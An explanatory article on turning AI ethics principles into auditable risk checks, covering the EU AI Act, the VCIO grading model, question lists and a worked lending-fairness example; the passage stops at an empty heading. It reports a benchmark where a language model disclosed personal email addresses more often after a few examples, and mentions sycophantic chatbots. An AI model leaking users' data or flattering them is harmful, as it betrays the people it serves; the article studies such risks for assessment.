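# Using risk assessment to turn AI ethics principles into auditable checks

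## Why ethics principles came to be assessed as risks

Risk-based ethics assessment is a family of methods for checking whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system follows stated ethical principles. An assessor takes a principle such as fairness or privacy and asks how the system could harm what the principle protects. The assessor then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, decides what to do about it, and records the answers so that somebody else can check them. Companies and public bodies already use such methods, and European Union law will require versions of them for some systems from December 2027.

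### The principles and what they leave open

An AI ethics principle is a general statement of what an AI system should respect or promote. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published sets of principles, according to *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019). These sets overlap a good deal. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) compared five prominent sets and found an emerging consensus, but a fragile one, because each set has gaps and slightly different wording.

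The best-known European list comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the European Commission appointed. The group published its guidelines in April 2019 and later turned them into an assessment list called ALTAI. The guidelines contain seven requirements, which Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, a library entry on the document, names in full. In plain terms they come to this:

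- **Human agency and oversight:** people can understand the system well enough to steer or overrule it.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system works reliably, resists attack and does little damage when it fails.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the organisation protects personal data and uses data fit for the purpose.
- **Transparency:** people can find out how the system reaches its results, and that they are dealing with a machine.
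- **Non-discrimination and fairness:** the system does not unjustly disadvantage anyone.
- **Environmental and societal wellbeing:** the system does not damage the environment or society at large.
- **Accountability:** somebody answers for what the system does.

Hardly anyone objects to these principles, but they are hard to use when making a decision. Suppose a lender uses an AI model to score 20,000 loan applications a year from two groups, A and B. If everyone got a loan, 20% of group A and 40% of group B would default (fail to repay).

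Suppose the model predicted perfectly who would repay. It would approve 80 of every 100 applicants in group A and 60 of every 100 in group B. This is fair if fairness means lending to everyone who would repay, but unfair if it means equal approval rates, since the rates differ by 20 percentage points. The fairness requirement doesn't specify which definition the lender should use.

Mittelstadt's objection to the principles is largely about cases like this one. He calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", a philosophical term for ideas that people can sincerely and rationally interpret in conflicting ways, depending on their political and philosophical beliefs. People who agree on the word don't discover that they disagree about its meaning until somebody turns it into a concrete requirement and tries it. Wide support for a principle also doesn't mean that people support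 the requirements derived from it. Each step from principle to norm to technical specification involves a new value judgement and needs its own justification.

Mittelstadt bases his argument on a comparison with medicine, whose four classic principles closely resemble those in the AI lists. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have centuries of professional norms. They also have tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and licensing, and they can lose their licence. AI developers, he argues, have little of this. He also cites a meta-analysis of codes of conduct, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

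Mittelstadt grants that principles focus public debate and that, at best, a vague principle lets people adapt it to their own setting. Part of his argument is also out of date. He wrote in 2019 that AI had no unified regulatory framework, and the EU has since passed one. His complaint about missing methods was harder to answer. Morley and colleagues made it too, describing a large gap between principles and practice and attributing it partly to subjectivity and a lack of standards.

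### From a principle to a risk

Engineers and regulators already used risk assessment to deal with possible harms. *Putting AI ethics to work*, a review of AI ethics tools, traces the practice to the late 1960s. The US National Environmental Policy Act introduced environmental impact statements, and a 1969 article on what society is willing to pay for safety set out a quantitative approach to risk, including the idea of trading risks against benefits. Privacy impact assessments, modelled on the environmental ones, followed in the mid-1990s, and EU data protection law later adopted a version of them. Many AI ethics frameworks build on this tradition.

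In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) explicitly linked risk assessment to principles. As part of a longer audit procedure, they proposed centring the risk analysis on the failure to achieve a principle's objective. They accepted Mittelstadt's point that the industry lacked proven methods, but thought that an organisation's declared principles could serve as the standard for judging its products in the absence of anything more formal. They based their proposal on failure modes and effects analysis, in which safety engineers list the ways a design could fail so that they can prevent the failures that matter most. In the ethical version, the assessor lists breaches of principles such as fairness instead of mechanical faults such as a stuck valve. As far as Raji and colleagues knew, nobody had yet applied this method to ethical risks in AI products at production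 scale.

Raji and colleagues imagined two products that show why assessing risk might help. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. It may not work for people with autism or people whose culture has other norms about smiling, but at worst some customers feel excluded and annoyed. The other is a tool that screens for child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may end with an injured or dead child. The same five principles apply to both products, so a company needs to consider the likelihood and severity of harm to see why it should treat them differently. Raji and colleagues conclude that the company could launch the booth after some changes, but might have to stall or cancel the screening tool.

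The usual reference for the steps of such an analysis is ISO 31000, a risk management guideline from the International Organization for Standardization, written for any organisation and any kind of risk. For the lender, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. **Scope.** The lender settles which system and which people the assessment covers, and how much risk it is prepared to accept.
2. **Identify.** It lists what could go wrong. The model might refuse people who would have repaid, expose their financial records, or turn them down for reasons that nobody can explain.
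3. **Analyse.** It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. If the model wrongly refused 1% of all applications, that would be 200 a year.
4. **Evaluate.** It compares the estimates with the level of risk it said it would accept, and picks out the risks that need action.
5. **Treat.** It changes the model, adds human review, or drops the project. The risk that remains after safeguards is the residual risk.
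6. **Monitor.** It goes through the steps again as the applicants, the economy or the model change.

Consultation and record-keeping accompany all six. Methods made for AI are similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of such methods, found that most involve identifying risks, ranking them, planning mitigations, monitoring the results and communicating the findings, although they share no standard process or vocabulary.

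Moving risk assessment from business to ethics changes whose losses count. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a company's objectives may be profit or reputation. When a lender wrongly refuses a loan, it loses some interest, but the applicant may go without a car and lose a job as a result. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore counts "a risk to who?" among the most important questions in any evaluation. One way to include the applicant's loss in the assessment is to make the ethics principle the objective, as Raji and colleagues do.

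Risk assessment still leaves the lender to decide what fairness means before anyone can count breaches, so the problem of contested concepts that Mittelstadt raised now arises in the first step, when the lender sets the scope. He also warned that people would oversimplify ethical debates to make the concepts computable, and a table of risk scores could easily do that. Raji and colleagues cite critics who hold that governance based solely on risk cannot anticipate the most profound effects of new technology, with the 2008 financial crisis as the example, and they want open "what if" questions asked alongside the scoring. The process does at least require the lender to write down which interpretation of fairness it chose and what consequences it expects, so an applicant, a colleague or a regulator who sees the record can dispute a particular line of it.

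### Assessment, audit and conformity assessment

People use the names for these exercises loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. The differences lie in who does the work, when, and against what.

| | Who does it | When | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Usually the organisation that builds or uses the system | Mostly before use, then again as things change | The level of risk that the organisation or the law accepts |
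| Impact assessment | The same organisation, sometimes with affected people or outside experts | Mostly before use | People's rights, interests and surroundings |
| Audit | Someone independent of the work under review, inside or outside the organisation | Usually once the system is in use, sometimes before launch | Stated criteria, such as a law, a standard or a company policy |
| Conformity assessment | The provider or, in some cases, an outside body | Before the system goes on the market | The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems |

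Risk assessment and impact assessment are closely related. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, an impact assessment covers both good and bad effects, while a risk assessment covers only harm and its likelihood. Both are forecasts, whereas an audit checks something already done or claimed. For example, an analyst at the lender who estimates that the model will wrongly refuse 1% of applications is assessing a risk. Someone who later checks whether the analyst used the data that the lender's policy prescribes, and whether the lending records support the estimate, is auditing.

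Writers disagree about whether an auditor has to be an outsider. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes audits as external scrutiny. Raji and colleagues assign them to a dedicated team of company employees, because outsiders seldom see training data or intermediate versions of a model and an internal team can step in before launch. They admit that such auditors share an interest with the people they audit. They quote a definition from the engineering association IEEE, in which an audit is an "independent evaluation" of conformance to regulations, standards or plans. The definition does not specify who has to employ the evaluator.

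### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts the risk approach into law. Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The amendments of July 2026 left this definition unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The relevant harms are those to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method for combining probability and severity anywhere from the Act's original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines.

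The Act sorts systems into categories, four by the European Commission's count, and attaches duties to each. It bans nine practices as unacceptable risks, including social scoring. The ninth ban, on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child abuse material, took effect this month. High-risk systems face strict requirements. The Commission's examples include credit scoring that denies people a loan, so the invented lender's model is high-risk. A third category, which includes chatbots, carries disclosure duties. The Act adds no rules for other systems, such as spam filters. Gasiola and colleagues count only three levels, because some legal scholars do not regard the disclosure duties as a separate level of risk.

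For high-risk systems, two duties matter most here. The first falls on the provider, the party that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 9, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The steps closely resemble the ISO ones: identify and analyse the foreseeable risks, estimate and evaluate them, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures, and revisit the analysis using data from actual use. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and must reduce the residual risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". The article sets no figure for that level, and it covers only risks that can reasonably be reduced through design, development or technical information.

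The second duty falls on certain deployers, the parties that use a system under their own authority. Article 27 in the same edition requires them to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms those people risk, how humans will oversee the system, and what happens if those harms occur, including how people can complain. It then notifies the supervising authority of the results. The duty applies mainly to public bodies and to private firms that provide public services, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, a law firm's guide, notes that it also covers anyone who uses AI to evaluate creditworthiness, which includes purely private lenders.

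Neither duty applies yet. The high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring were due to apply in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The lawmakers said they postponed the rules because the technical standards and national supervisory bodies were behind schedule. The Commission confirmed the December 2027 date for the FRIA in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026). From 2 December 2027, a lender that built its own scoring model will have to do both the risk management and the FRIA, because it is both provider and deployer. If it bought the model from a vendor that sells it under the vendor's own name, the vendor will be responsible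 for the risk management and the lender for the FRIA.

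## From a principle to something that can be checked

An assessor of the lender's scoring model has to find out whether it treats applicants unfairly. The lender's records show how many people in each group applied, how many got a loan and how many repaid, but they don't measure fairness directly. Someone has to decide which of these facts bear on fairness and which figures would count as bad. Several organisations have published methods for working out which facts to check for a given principle.

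### The four levels of the VCIO model

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The model comes from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), a report by philosophers, computer scientists, engineers and social scientists, mostly at German institutions. The group was led by VDE, a German engineering association that also writes technical standards, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation.

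A value is a general ethical concern, such as transparency, that should guide what people do. A criterion defines what fulfils or violates the value. Usually nobody can observe a criterion directly, so the model also has indicators, which the group phrases as questions. The observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst, and an assessor picks the one that matches the facts.

For transparency, the group proposed three criteria and twelve indicators. The table shows one indicator for each criterion, slightly reworded.

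| Criterion | Indicator | Best answer | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of where the data came from | Does anyone document the data's origin? | Full logs of all training and operating data, with version control | No logs |
| Disclosure of the model's properties | Is this the simplest and most intelligible model, given the accuracy needed? | Yes, and the developer evaluated this | The developer never evaluated this |
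| Accessibility | Who can see information about the data and the model? | Everyone | Nobody |

The group puts two more answers between "everyone" and "nobody": all people directly affected, and only intermediaries such as regulators, researchers and courts. An assessor can determine which answer applies to the lender by finding out who can open the documents. The assessor doesn't have to decide what transparency means, because the group already did that when it wrote the table.

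The group holds that nobody can logically deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, and that each level needs its own deliberation. Its example is a lake whose water quality somebody wants to protect. People who drink from the lake want little phosphate in it, while people who fish there want more because the fish's food chain depends on it. Both can accept phosphate as the indicator and still disagree about whether a laboratory result is good or bad. The group calls such disputes "indicator politics".

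### From answers to a grade

The group wanted to show the results on a label like the energy efficiency labels on household appliances. The label would carry one letter, from A (best) to G, for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

Somebody has to combine many answers into one letter. Suppose the lender's transparency depends only on the three indicators in the table, and its answers earn an A, an A and a D. If A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on down to G as 6, the average is 1, which is a B. If transparency can only get a grade that every indicator reaches, the result is a D.

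The group recommended minimum requirements, as in the second calculation, because it considered every indicator necessary. Looking for bias, for example, has no effect if the developer then does nothing about it. The group admitted that once a weak indicator sets the grade, the developer gains little by improving the others, so it suggested adding a plus sign to the grade to reward extra effort.

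The letters describe a system regardless of its use. A tool that predicts reoffending, for example, would get the same label in parole hearings as in planning a prisoner's return to society. A separate risk matrix would help decide which letters are good enough for each use. All this was a proposal, and the group called its tables work in progress. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *From principles to practice*, a web page about the report, acknowledges that nobody had yet tested the label, the model or the matrix in practice.

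The VDE specification *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned the sketch into a form an assessor could fill in. It listed graded answers for each indicator, reduced the values to five, with "fairness" in place of "justice", and replaced the minimum requirements with rounded averages. To limit the problems caused by averaging, it allowed for "negative anchor" indicators. A G on one of these gives the whole criterion a G, whatever the other answers are.

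The anchors work only within a criterion, so good grades on some criteria can offset a G on another. Fairness has three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. A lender with no fairness definition, no fairness metrics and no analysis of its data for bias could get a G on the first. If it monitored its suppliers well and ran its servers on renewable energy, it might get an A on the other two. Those scores of 6, 0 and 0 would average 2, giving the lender a C for fairness.

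One indicator on the label grades whether the developer has metrics for tracking fairness. A developer with a single metric gets a grade near the bottom. To get an A, it must have several metrics that match its own definition of fairness, have developed them with the people affected, and have made them public. The grade doesn't depend on what the metrics show, so a lender could earn an A on this indicator even if its published figures showed a large gap between groups.

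### The Karlsruhe extension

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, revised the model in *Implementing AI ethics* (2025). Hillerbrand had belonged to the original group. Their version, VPCIO, adds principles between values and criteria. They define a value as a desirable state and a principle as guidance on how to act. They keep only three values (well-being, justice and understanding) and reclassify transparency, privacy and accountability as principles. The extra level makes the route from value to evidence easier to follow and ties it to the published guidelines, most of which list principles, but assessors still have to justify each step along that route.

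Martin and colleagues' change to the grading has larger consequences. In the 2022 version, only a G counts as failing a necessary indicator. They argue that a D can already be unacceptable where lives are at stake, and that the failure should sometimes lower the grade of the whole value. Their main example is a fictional assessment of a robot that searches for radiological hazards. The robot's protection against attacks gets a D on an indicator they treat as necessary. Well-being, the value this affects, then gets a D if the failure carries up to it, rather than the B that averaging gives if the failure stops at the criterion.

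They apply the same idea to discrimination, again with invented facts. Suppose the robot detects 95% of people in a danger zone but only 50% of people of colour. They think this failure should also count against the higher-level value of justice, because the robot may be someone's only chance of rescue. Now suppose a photo face-swapping app works worse when the two people differ in skin colour. They think one could reasonably count this failure only against non-discrimination, as long as users can see that poor rating.

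This repairs the lender's odd C, as long as somebody decides in advance which failures carry upwards. But it gives up part of the label's purpose, which was to let buyers compare products. The original letters applied to a system, whereas a VPCIO grade applies to a system in a particular use. The fairness indicators that Martin and colleagues adopted also assess procedures, so somebody would have to add a threshold for results before a gap in detection rates could lead to a failing grade.

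### Question lists

Many organisations use a simpler method, a list of questions. ALTAI, the EU expert group's list, has more than a hundred. An organisation answers them and gets recommendations for each requirement.

Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022), in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, drew on their experience of running such assessments with AI teams. They consider ALTAI a good core for an assessment but find its advice too general to act on. One of its recommendations is to "establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system", which leaves a team roughly where it started. They propose three additions:

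1. A map of everyone the system affects, directly or indirectly, showing how much each group stands to gain or lose and how aware of this it is.
2. A map of how data moves through the system, because general questions about privacy rarely lead teams to specific problems.
3. A table of risks. Each row names the people most affected, scores the likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and gives a countermeasure.

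Gavornik and colleagues give a sample table for a facial recognition system. One row covers the risk that people have no way to avoid biometric identification, which they rate 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact. The countermeasure is guidance for the companies that install the system, such as providing a separate conventional entrance. A team can give that guidance, and an outsider can check whether the entrance exists. They report that the additions helped, but their position paper doesn't compare teams that used them with teams that didn't.

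Another weakness of a long list is that people in different jobs answer different parts of it, and nobody compares the answers. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried to fix this in *Responsible AI Question Bank*. They collected 382 questions from five existing frameworks, including ALTAI, merged those that overlapped, and later added questions drawn from the EU AI Act and an international management standard. The resulting bank has 245 questions under Australia's eight AI ethics principles, on three linked levels.

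Lee and colleagues use interpretability as an example. An executive answers the broad question "Does the outcome result in something that all users can understand?" A manager answers whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start. A developer answers whether the team looked for the simplest and most interpretable model possible. Lee and colleagues treat the detailed answers as a crude measure of the answer to the broad question. If the executive answers yes and the developer answers no, an assessor knows which answers to investigate.

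The question bank has 32 questions on fairness. One top-level question is whether the organisation evaluates its data and models for bias and documents the results. The lender could truthfully answer yes regardless of how it defined fairness or what it found. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no questions can encourage a "checkbox mentality", in which a very poor document counts as much as a good one, and they want answers backed by evidence. Coverage is also uneven, with 57 questions on accountability and four on contestability, which covers a refused applicant's chance to challenge the decision.

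### Tests built from audit practice

Most of these questions concern what an organisation has done, but an auditor can also test how the system behaves. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe how Eticas, the auditing firm they work for, gets from a named risk to a grade. The taxonomy contains 70 specific risks in ten categories. It lists the ways each risk shows up in practice, called mechanisms, and the firm attaches its tests to these.

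Galdon Clavell and colleagues use the leakage of personal data as their worked example. One mechanism is disclosure, in which a model reveals personal details that somebody entered earlier. The test places email addresses in the model's input and measures how often they appear in its output. They used published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model disclosed the addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a model doing so, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three.

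The firm then converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5, using bands it set in advance. The three rates become 1, 4 and 5. The highest severity determines the grade, which is E on a scale from A to E. The firm also notes that the problem is systemic, because two of the three tests scored 3 or more. Averaging the rates would have given 45% and hidden the most useful finding, that a single example was enough to break down the model's refusals.

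The bands also reflect ethical judgements. The top band starts at 60% for disclosure but at 30% for memorisation, where a model repeats personal data from its training, because the person concerned never entered the data and may not know that the model has it.

The matching entry for the lender covers worse outcomes for protected groups. It lists four mechanisms, including the uneven distribution of opportunities such as credit. Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish thresholds only for the leakage example and keep the rest inside the firm, which sells audits. The lender can learn from the public entry that it should compare outcomes between groups, but not which outcome the firm would measure or how large a gap would earn an E. Outside critics can't dispute thresholds they haven't seen. The firm also describes the published bands as a first attempt.

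Measuring behaviour can also miss problems, because a lender could pass this year's test with a small gap and have nobody checking whether the gap grows next year. The procedural questions in ALTAI and VCIO would reveal that lack of monitoring.

### The lender's fairness, measured two ways

Suppose the lender wants to measure fairness with one number and has two versions of its model. Each group has 10,000 applicants and, as before, 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay a loan. Version 1 approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default, in both groups. Version 2 lowers the score that group B needs until both groups get loans at the same rate. (This example leaves aside whether the law allows separate cut-offs.) The lender decides that a model fails if the gap between the groups is more than 5 percentage points.

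| | Check 1 | Check 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Both groups get loans equally often | People who would repay get loans equally often in both groups |
| Indicator | Gap in approval rates | Gap in approval rates among people who would repay |
| Version 1 | A 74%, B 58%: gap of 16 points, fail | A 90%, B 90%: no gap, pass |
| Version 2 | A 74%, B 74%: no gap, pass | A 90%, B 98%: gap of 8 points, fail |

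Check 1 is defensible because group B's lower repayment rate may result from past exclusion, and people without credit find it harder to build the wealth that would make them safer borrowers. Check 2 is also defensible, since a loan that ends in default can ruin the borrower, so a lender should treat people alike when they are equally able to repay. The disagreement is over which criterion to use, so it arises before anyone measures anything. The result also depends on the tolerance, since version 2 would pass both checks with a limit of 10 points.

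The checks also need different evidence. The lender can run check 1 on its application records at any time. Check 2 has to wait until borrowers repay or default, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Version 1 refuses 6,800 applicants a year, about a third of the total. The lender would have to estimate how many of them would have repaid, so an auditor would have to check that estimate as well as the lender's records.

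### Does a pass show that the system is fair?

The example leads to the main objection to all these methods, which runs as follows.

1. A principle such as fairness has several defensible readings, and they conflict.
2. A check needs a definite indicator, and a definite indicator expresses one reading.
3. The result depends only on what the indicator measures.
4. So a pass shows that the system conforms to one reading. It doesn't show that the system conforms to the principle.

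The first premise, Mittelstadt's point about contested concepts, is hard to deny for fairness in lending but has less force for some other principles. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, note that developers can verify reliability with numbers but can check some other principles only against good development practice. People can disagree about how reliable a system should be, but they less often disagree about what "reliability" means.

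The first of two ways to resist the second premise is to use several indicators at once. In the AI Ethics Impact Group's table for justice, the best answer on training data requires equal approval rates (demographic parity), equal approval rates among people who would repay (equality of opportunity) and, in addition, equal approval rates among people who would default (equality of odds). When default rates differ between groups, as they do here, a model can meet all three only if it approves people who would default as readily as people who would repay, which makes it useless to a lender. Even when the indicators are compatible, someone has to decide what happens if a model passes one and fails another, and that decision is also an interpretation of fairness.

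The other way is to grade procedures and leave the definition to the developer, as Hauschke and Hildebrandt do. Their specification doesn't favor either check 1 or check 2. A pass therefore shows even less, because the lender could get the same grade for its fairness metrics with either version of the model.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it limits what we can infer from a pass more than from a fail. A robot that finds 95% of people in one group and 50% in another fails every defensible reading of non-discrimination. When a system fails every reasonable reading, assessors can condemn it without first agreeing on a definition. These methods are therefore better at exposing plain violations than at certifying that a system is ethical.

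An indicator can also be a poor measure of a reading of a principle that everyone accepts. The lender's estimates for refused applicants might be wrong, or a bias report might exist even though nobody did the analysis properly. In *Ethics as a service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) complain that tools of this kind set standards for AI systems but are not tested. Several of these researchers worked for or advised Digital Catapult, which offers start-ups such a tool, so the criticism applies to their own work too. They also warn that developers may choose whichever reading of a principle suits them. For example, a lender that already uses version 1 has a reason to prefer check 2.

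The easiest reply is to publish the choice. Under the 2022 specification, a developer gets no better than a D for its fairness definition unless the public can easily access the definition and the reasons for it. An applicants' association can then see that the lender chose check 2 and ask for the result of check 1. Publication would work better if the lender chose the check before seeing any results and then published both gaps. But publishing the choice doesn't make it right, and the lender can ignore criticism if nobody has the power to make it respond. A label with a single letter for fairness also doesn't show which definition the lender used.

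Another reply is to define the principle separately for each context, as Martin and colleagues recommend. If a regulator set one fairness measure for all lenders, their results would be comparable, and the rule would prevent convenient choices better than publication does. The regulator would still have to decide which measure to use, since both checks are defensible even within consumer lending. Morley and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which flexible tools let organisations choose what suits them and strict ones impose an answer where society has not agreed on one.

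The third reply is to involve the people affected in choosing a reading. In the 2022 specification, a fairness definition gets an A rather than a B if the target group and marginalised groups helped to write it. Morley and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose discourse ethics seeks to establish norms through open discussion. This reply comes closest to answering the objection, because if a principle has no single correct reading, the agreement of those who will live with the result is a good reason to adopt one.

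But people may disagree, as at the lake, and Morley and colleagues accept that the answer depends on whose views count and how they are combined. Moving from version 1 to version 2 would give group B 1,600 more loans a year, about 480 to people who would repay and 1,120 to people who would default. These two sets of people could reasonably want different things from a consultation, and nobody could tell them apart when choosing whom to invite.

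## What counts as an ethical harm, and how assessors find it

An ethical harm is damage to something that an ethical principle protects, such as a person's privacy or their chance of fair treatment. Most of the people harmed are outside the organisation that runs the system. An assessor has to distinguish ethical harms from technical failures, breaches of law and losses to the organisation, because each of these can happen without an ethical harm.

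| Event | Technical failure | Legal breach | Loss to the lender | Harm to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server crashes at night, when nobody is applying | Yes | No | Small | No |
| The lender forgets to notify the authority of its impact assessment | No | Yes | Possible fine | Not directly |
| A rival copies the scoring model | No | Not by the lender | Yes | No |
| The model works as designed and refuses reliable borrowers because they often move house | No | Perhaps not | Some lost interest | Yes |

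An assessor can easily miss a harm when nothing has broken. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, gives an example from medicine. An AI system for a screening programme may work correctly but still add to the false alarms and missed cases at clinics with poor diagnostic instruments. He also warns against assessing technical problems without asking whether they affect anyone's rights. A Dutch government questionnaire, for example, asks about data security and product features without linking them to rights, although a security weakness may not affect anyone's rights.

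A breach isn't always clearly distinct from a harm. Mantelero notes that in EU data protection law, breaking the rules can in itself reduce a person's protection, even if they suffer no concrete loss.

*Achieving a Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI* (Felländer, Rebane and colleagues, 2021) lists eight ways in which an organisation's AI can harm people: intrusion on privacy, discrimination, loss of autonomy, social exclusion, physical harm, exposure of private data, misinformation, and loss of access to public services. It separately lists four root causes: misuse or overuse of data, the creators' biases, immature data or models, and biased data. Keeping the lists separate is useful in practice because a team that writes "biased data" in its risk table has named a cause, but still has to work out who will be treated worse and how.

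### Hard and soft impacts

Writers on the ethics of technology distinguish hard impacts from soft ones. Hard impacts are those that people can count and mostly agree are bad, such as injuries, lost money or wrongly refused loans. Soft impacts are changes in people's autonomy, dignity or relations with one another. For example, people might stay in a bad job because they think a scoring model lowers the scores of people who change jobs. Nobody knows how many people do this, some would call it prudent, and the model causes it only through people's own decisions.

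Soft impacts can still be serious. Gasiola and colleagues point out that when someone's personal data leaks, the harm may be losing control over one's life, fearing future misuse or making more cautious choices, none of which leaves visible evidence. Courts sometimes compensate people for such harms. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. But the court only had to consider one claimant and one incident, whereas an assessor has to consider people who haven't encountered the system yet.

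A table with a column for numbers therefore tends to favour hard impacts. One remedy is to describe soft impacts more precisely, so that developers can act on them without having to count them. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) asked workshop teams to consider a companion chatbot. They treated "mental health" as too vague a risk for developers to act on, but accepted a sycophantic relationship with the chatbot as specific enough, because developers can respond by building in pauses or prompts to reflect.

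### Can a violation of rights be a risk?

Many of these harms are also violations of fundamental rights, and some legal scholars object to treating violations as risks. Gasiola and colleagues cite scholars who doubt that anyone can measure the value of a fundamental right without contradiction, including Gellert (2021) in *The role of the risk-based approach in the General data protection Regulation*. The objection has four steps.

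1. A fundamental right marks a line that nobody may cross without a justification that the law recognises.
2. Crossing the line without one is wrong, even if the victim loses nothing tangible and even if it seemed unlikely beforehand.
3. In risk scoring, an unlikely or seemingly mild violation gets a low score, and organisations accept low scores.
4. So risk scoring leads organisations to accept what they have no right to accept.

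Mantelero agrees with much of this but keeps the risk assessment. He argues that a high risk to fundamental rights can't count as acceptable, even though the AI Act generally accepts some residual risk. In his view, only a competing interest that prevails in a legal balancing test can justify restricting a right, and that test comes after the assessment. He also argues that mitigation can only make a violation less likely, because making it less severe would amount to accepting part of it. On this view, the assessor uses risk to forecast whether a violation will happen, not to decide whether it would be tolerable.

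Legislators can't impose the same duties on every AI system, so they need a way to sort the systems. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as doing this in two steps. It first weighs the harm to rights against the system's purpose, then weighs the remaining risk against the burden of regulation. For instance, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

They answer the objection by considering severity before probability. If a system affects the core of a right, the harm outweighs any purpose the system serves, although a very low probability might still justify strict rules instead of a ban. Gellert's distinction between two uses of risk helps explain why the two replies differ. The EU's data protection law uses risk to improve compliance, while the proposed AI Act used it to decide which systems to regulate, though Gellert finds the contrast less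 sharp than it first looks.

Two versions of the lender's model can be used to test these positions. Suppose the first version requires women to score ten points more than men with the same finances, which would certainly be discrimination. Under the objection, the lender must not use it. Mantelero would also reject it, since saving money is not a competing right. In his own example, lower traffic management costs don't justify tracking drivers in real time. Gasiola and colleagues would reject the model too if such unequal treatment affects the core of the right. If it didn't, their first step would be to weigh the lender's purpose, including its freedom to conduct business, so their answer is less certain.

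The objection is strongest here because estimating likelihood adds nothing when the violation is certain. A team that considers a refused car loan minor might even rate the violation "medium". The assessor should record the violation and tell the lender to change the model.

The second version counts gaps in employment against applicants. It might penalise women who took time off to raise children, but nobody has checked. Suppose the team puts the chance of this at 10%, and thinks the model would then wrongly refuse 300 women a year. The expected number of wrongful refusals is 30 a year, but the actual number would be either 0 or 300. The 10% reflects the team's uncertainty about whether the violation is happening, and doesn't make the violation less wrong if it is.

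The objection does not rule out a risk estimate understood this way. The lender has many such suspicions, and likelihood and severity are sensible grounds for deciding which to investigate first. But it can then test a suspicion by running the model on past applications. If the suspected pattern appears, the lender is back in the first case, and the earlier estimate of 10% is no excuse.

A known error rate also belongs with the first case. If the model unlawfully disadvantages one applicant in a thousand, each applicant's risk looks small, but it will disadvantage about 20 of the lender's 20,000 applicants every year. This is a problem for Mantelero's position, because he allows mitigation such as cutting the rate to one in ten thousand, and the lender would still know that it will violate the rights of about two people a year.

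The objection still matters as a limit on how a score may be used. Mantelero mentions a stricter position in data protection law that includes this limit, under which plans that would clearly violate rights can't lawfully go ahead and only borderline cases are assessed for likelihood and severity. This fits both versions of the lender's model well, provided someone other than the lender can challenge which cases it treats as borderline.

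### Asking first whether AI is needed

Before anyone lists harms, Mantelero wants the organisation to ask whether it needs an AI system at all. For example, the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for automated decisions, covers whether the organisation considered non-automated alternatives, why it preferred automation, and what would happen if it didn't use the system.

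The order matters because every later step takes the system as given. Once the lender has chosen a machine-learning model, its assessors will compare versions of that model. They are unlikely to notice that the lender might approve nearly as many reliable borrowers with a published table of five criteria, which any refused applicant could use to check the result by hand. Mantelero would repeat the question at the end, when the assessors know what the AI system puts at risk and can judge whether another solution would achieve the same result with less risk.

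The manual alternative deserves the same scrutiny, because loan officers can discriminate too and a slow process may leave people waiting for money they need. A lender that has already paid for the model is unlikely to decide against using it, which is a good reason to raise the question before it signs the contract.

### Ways of finding harms

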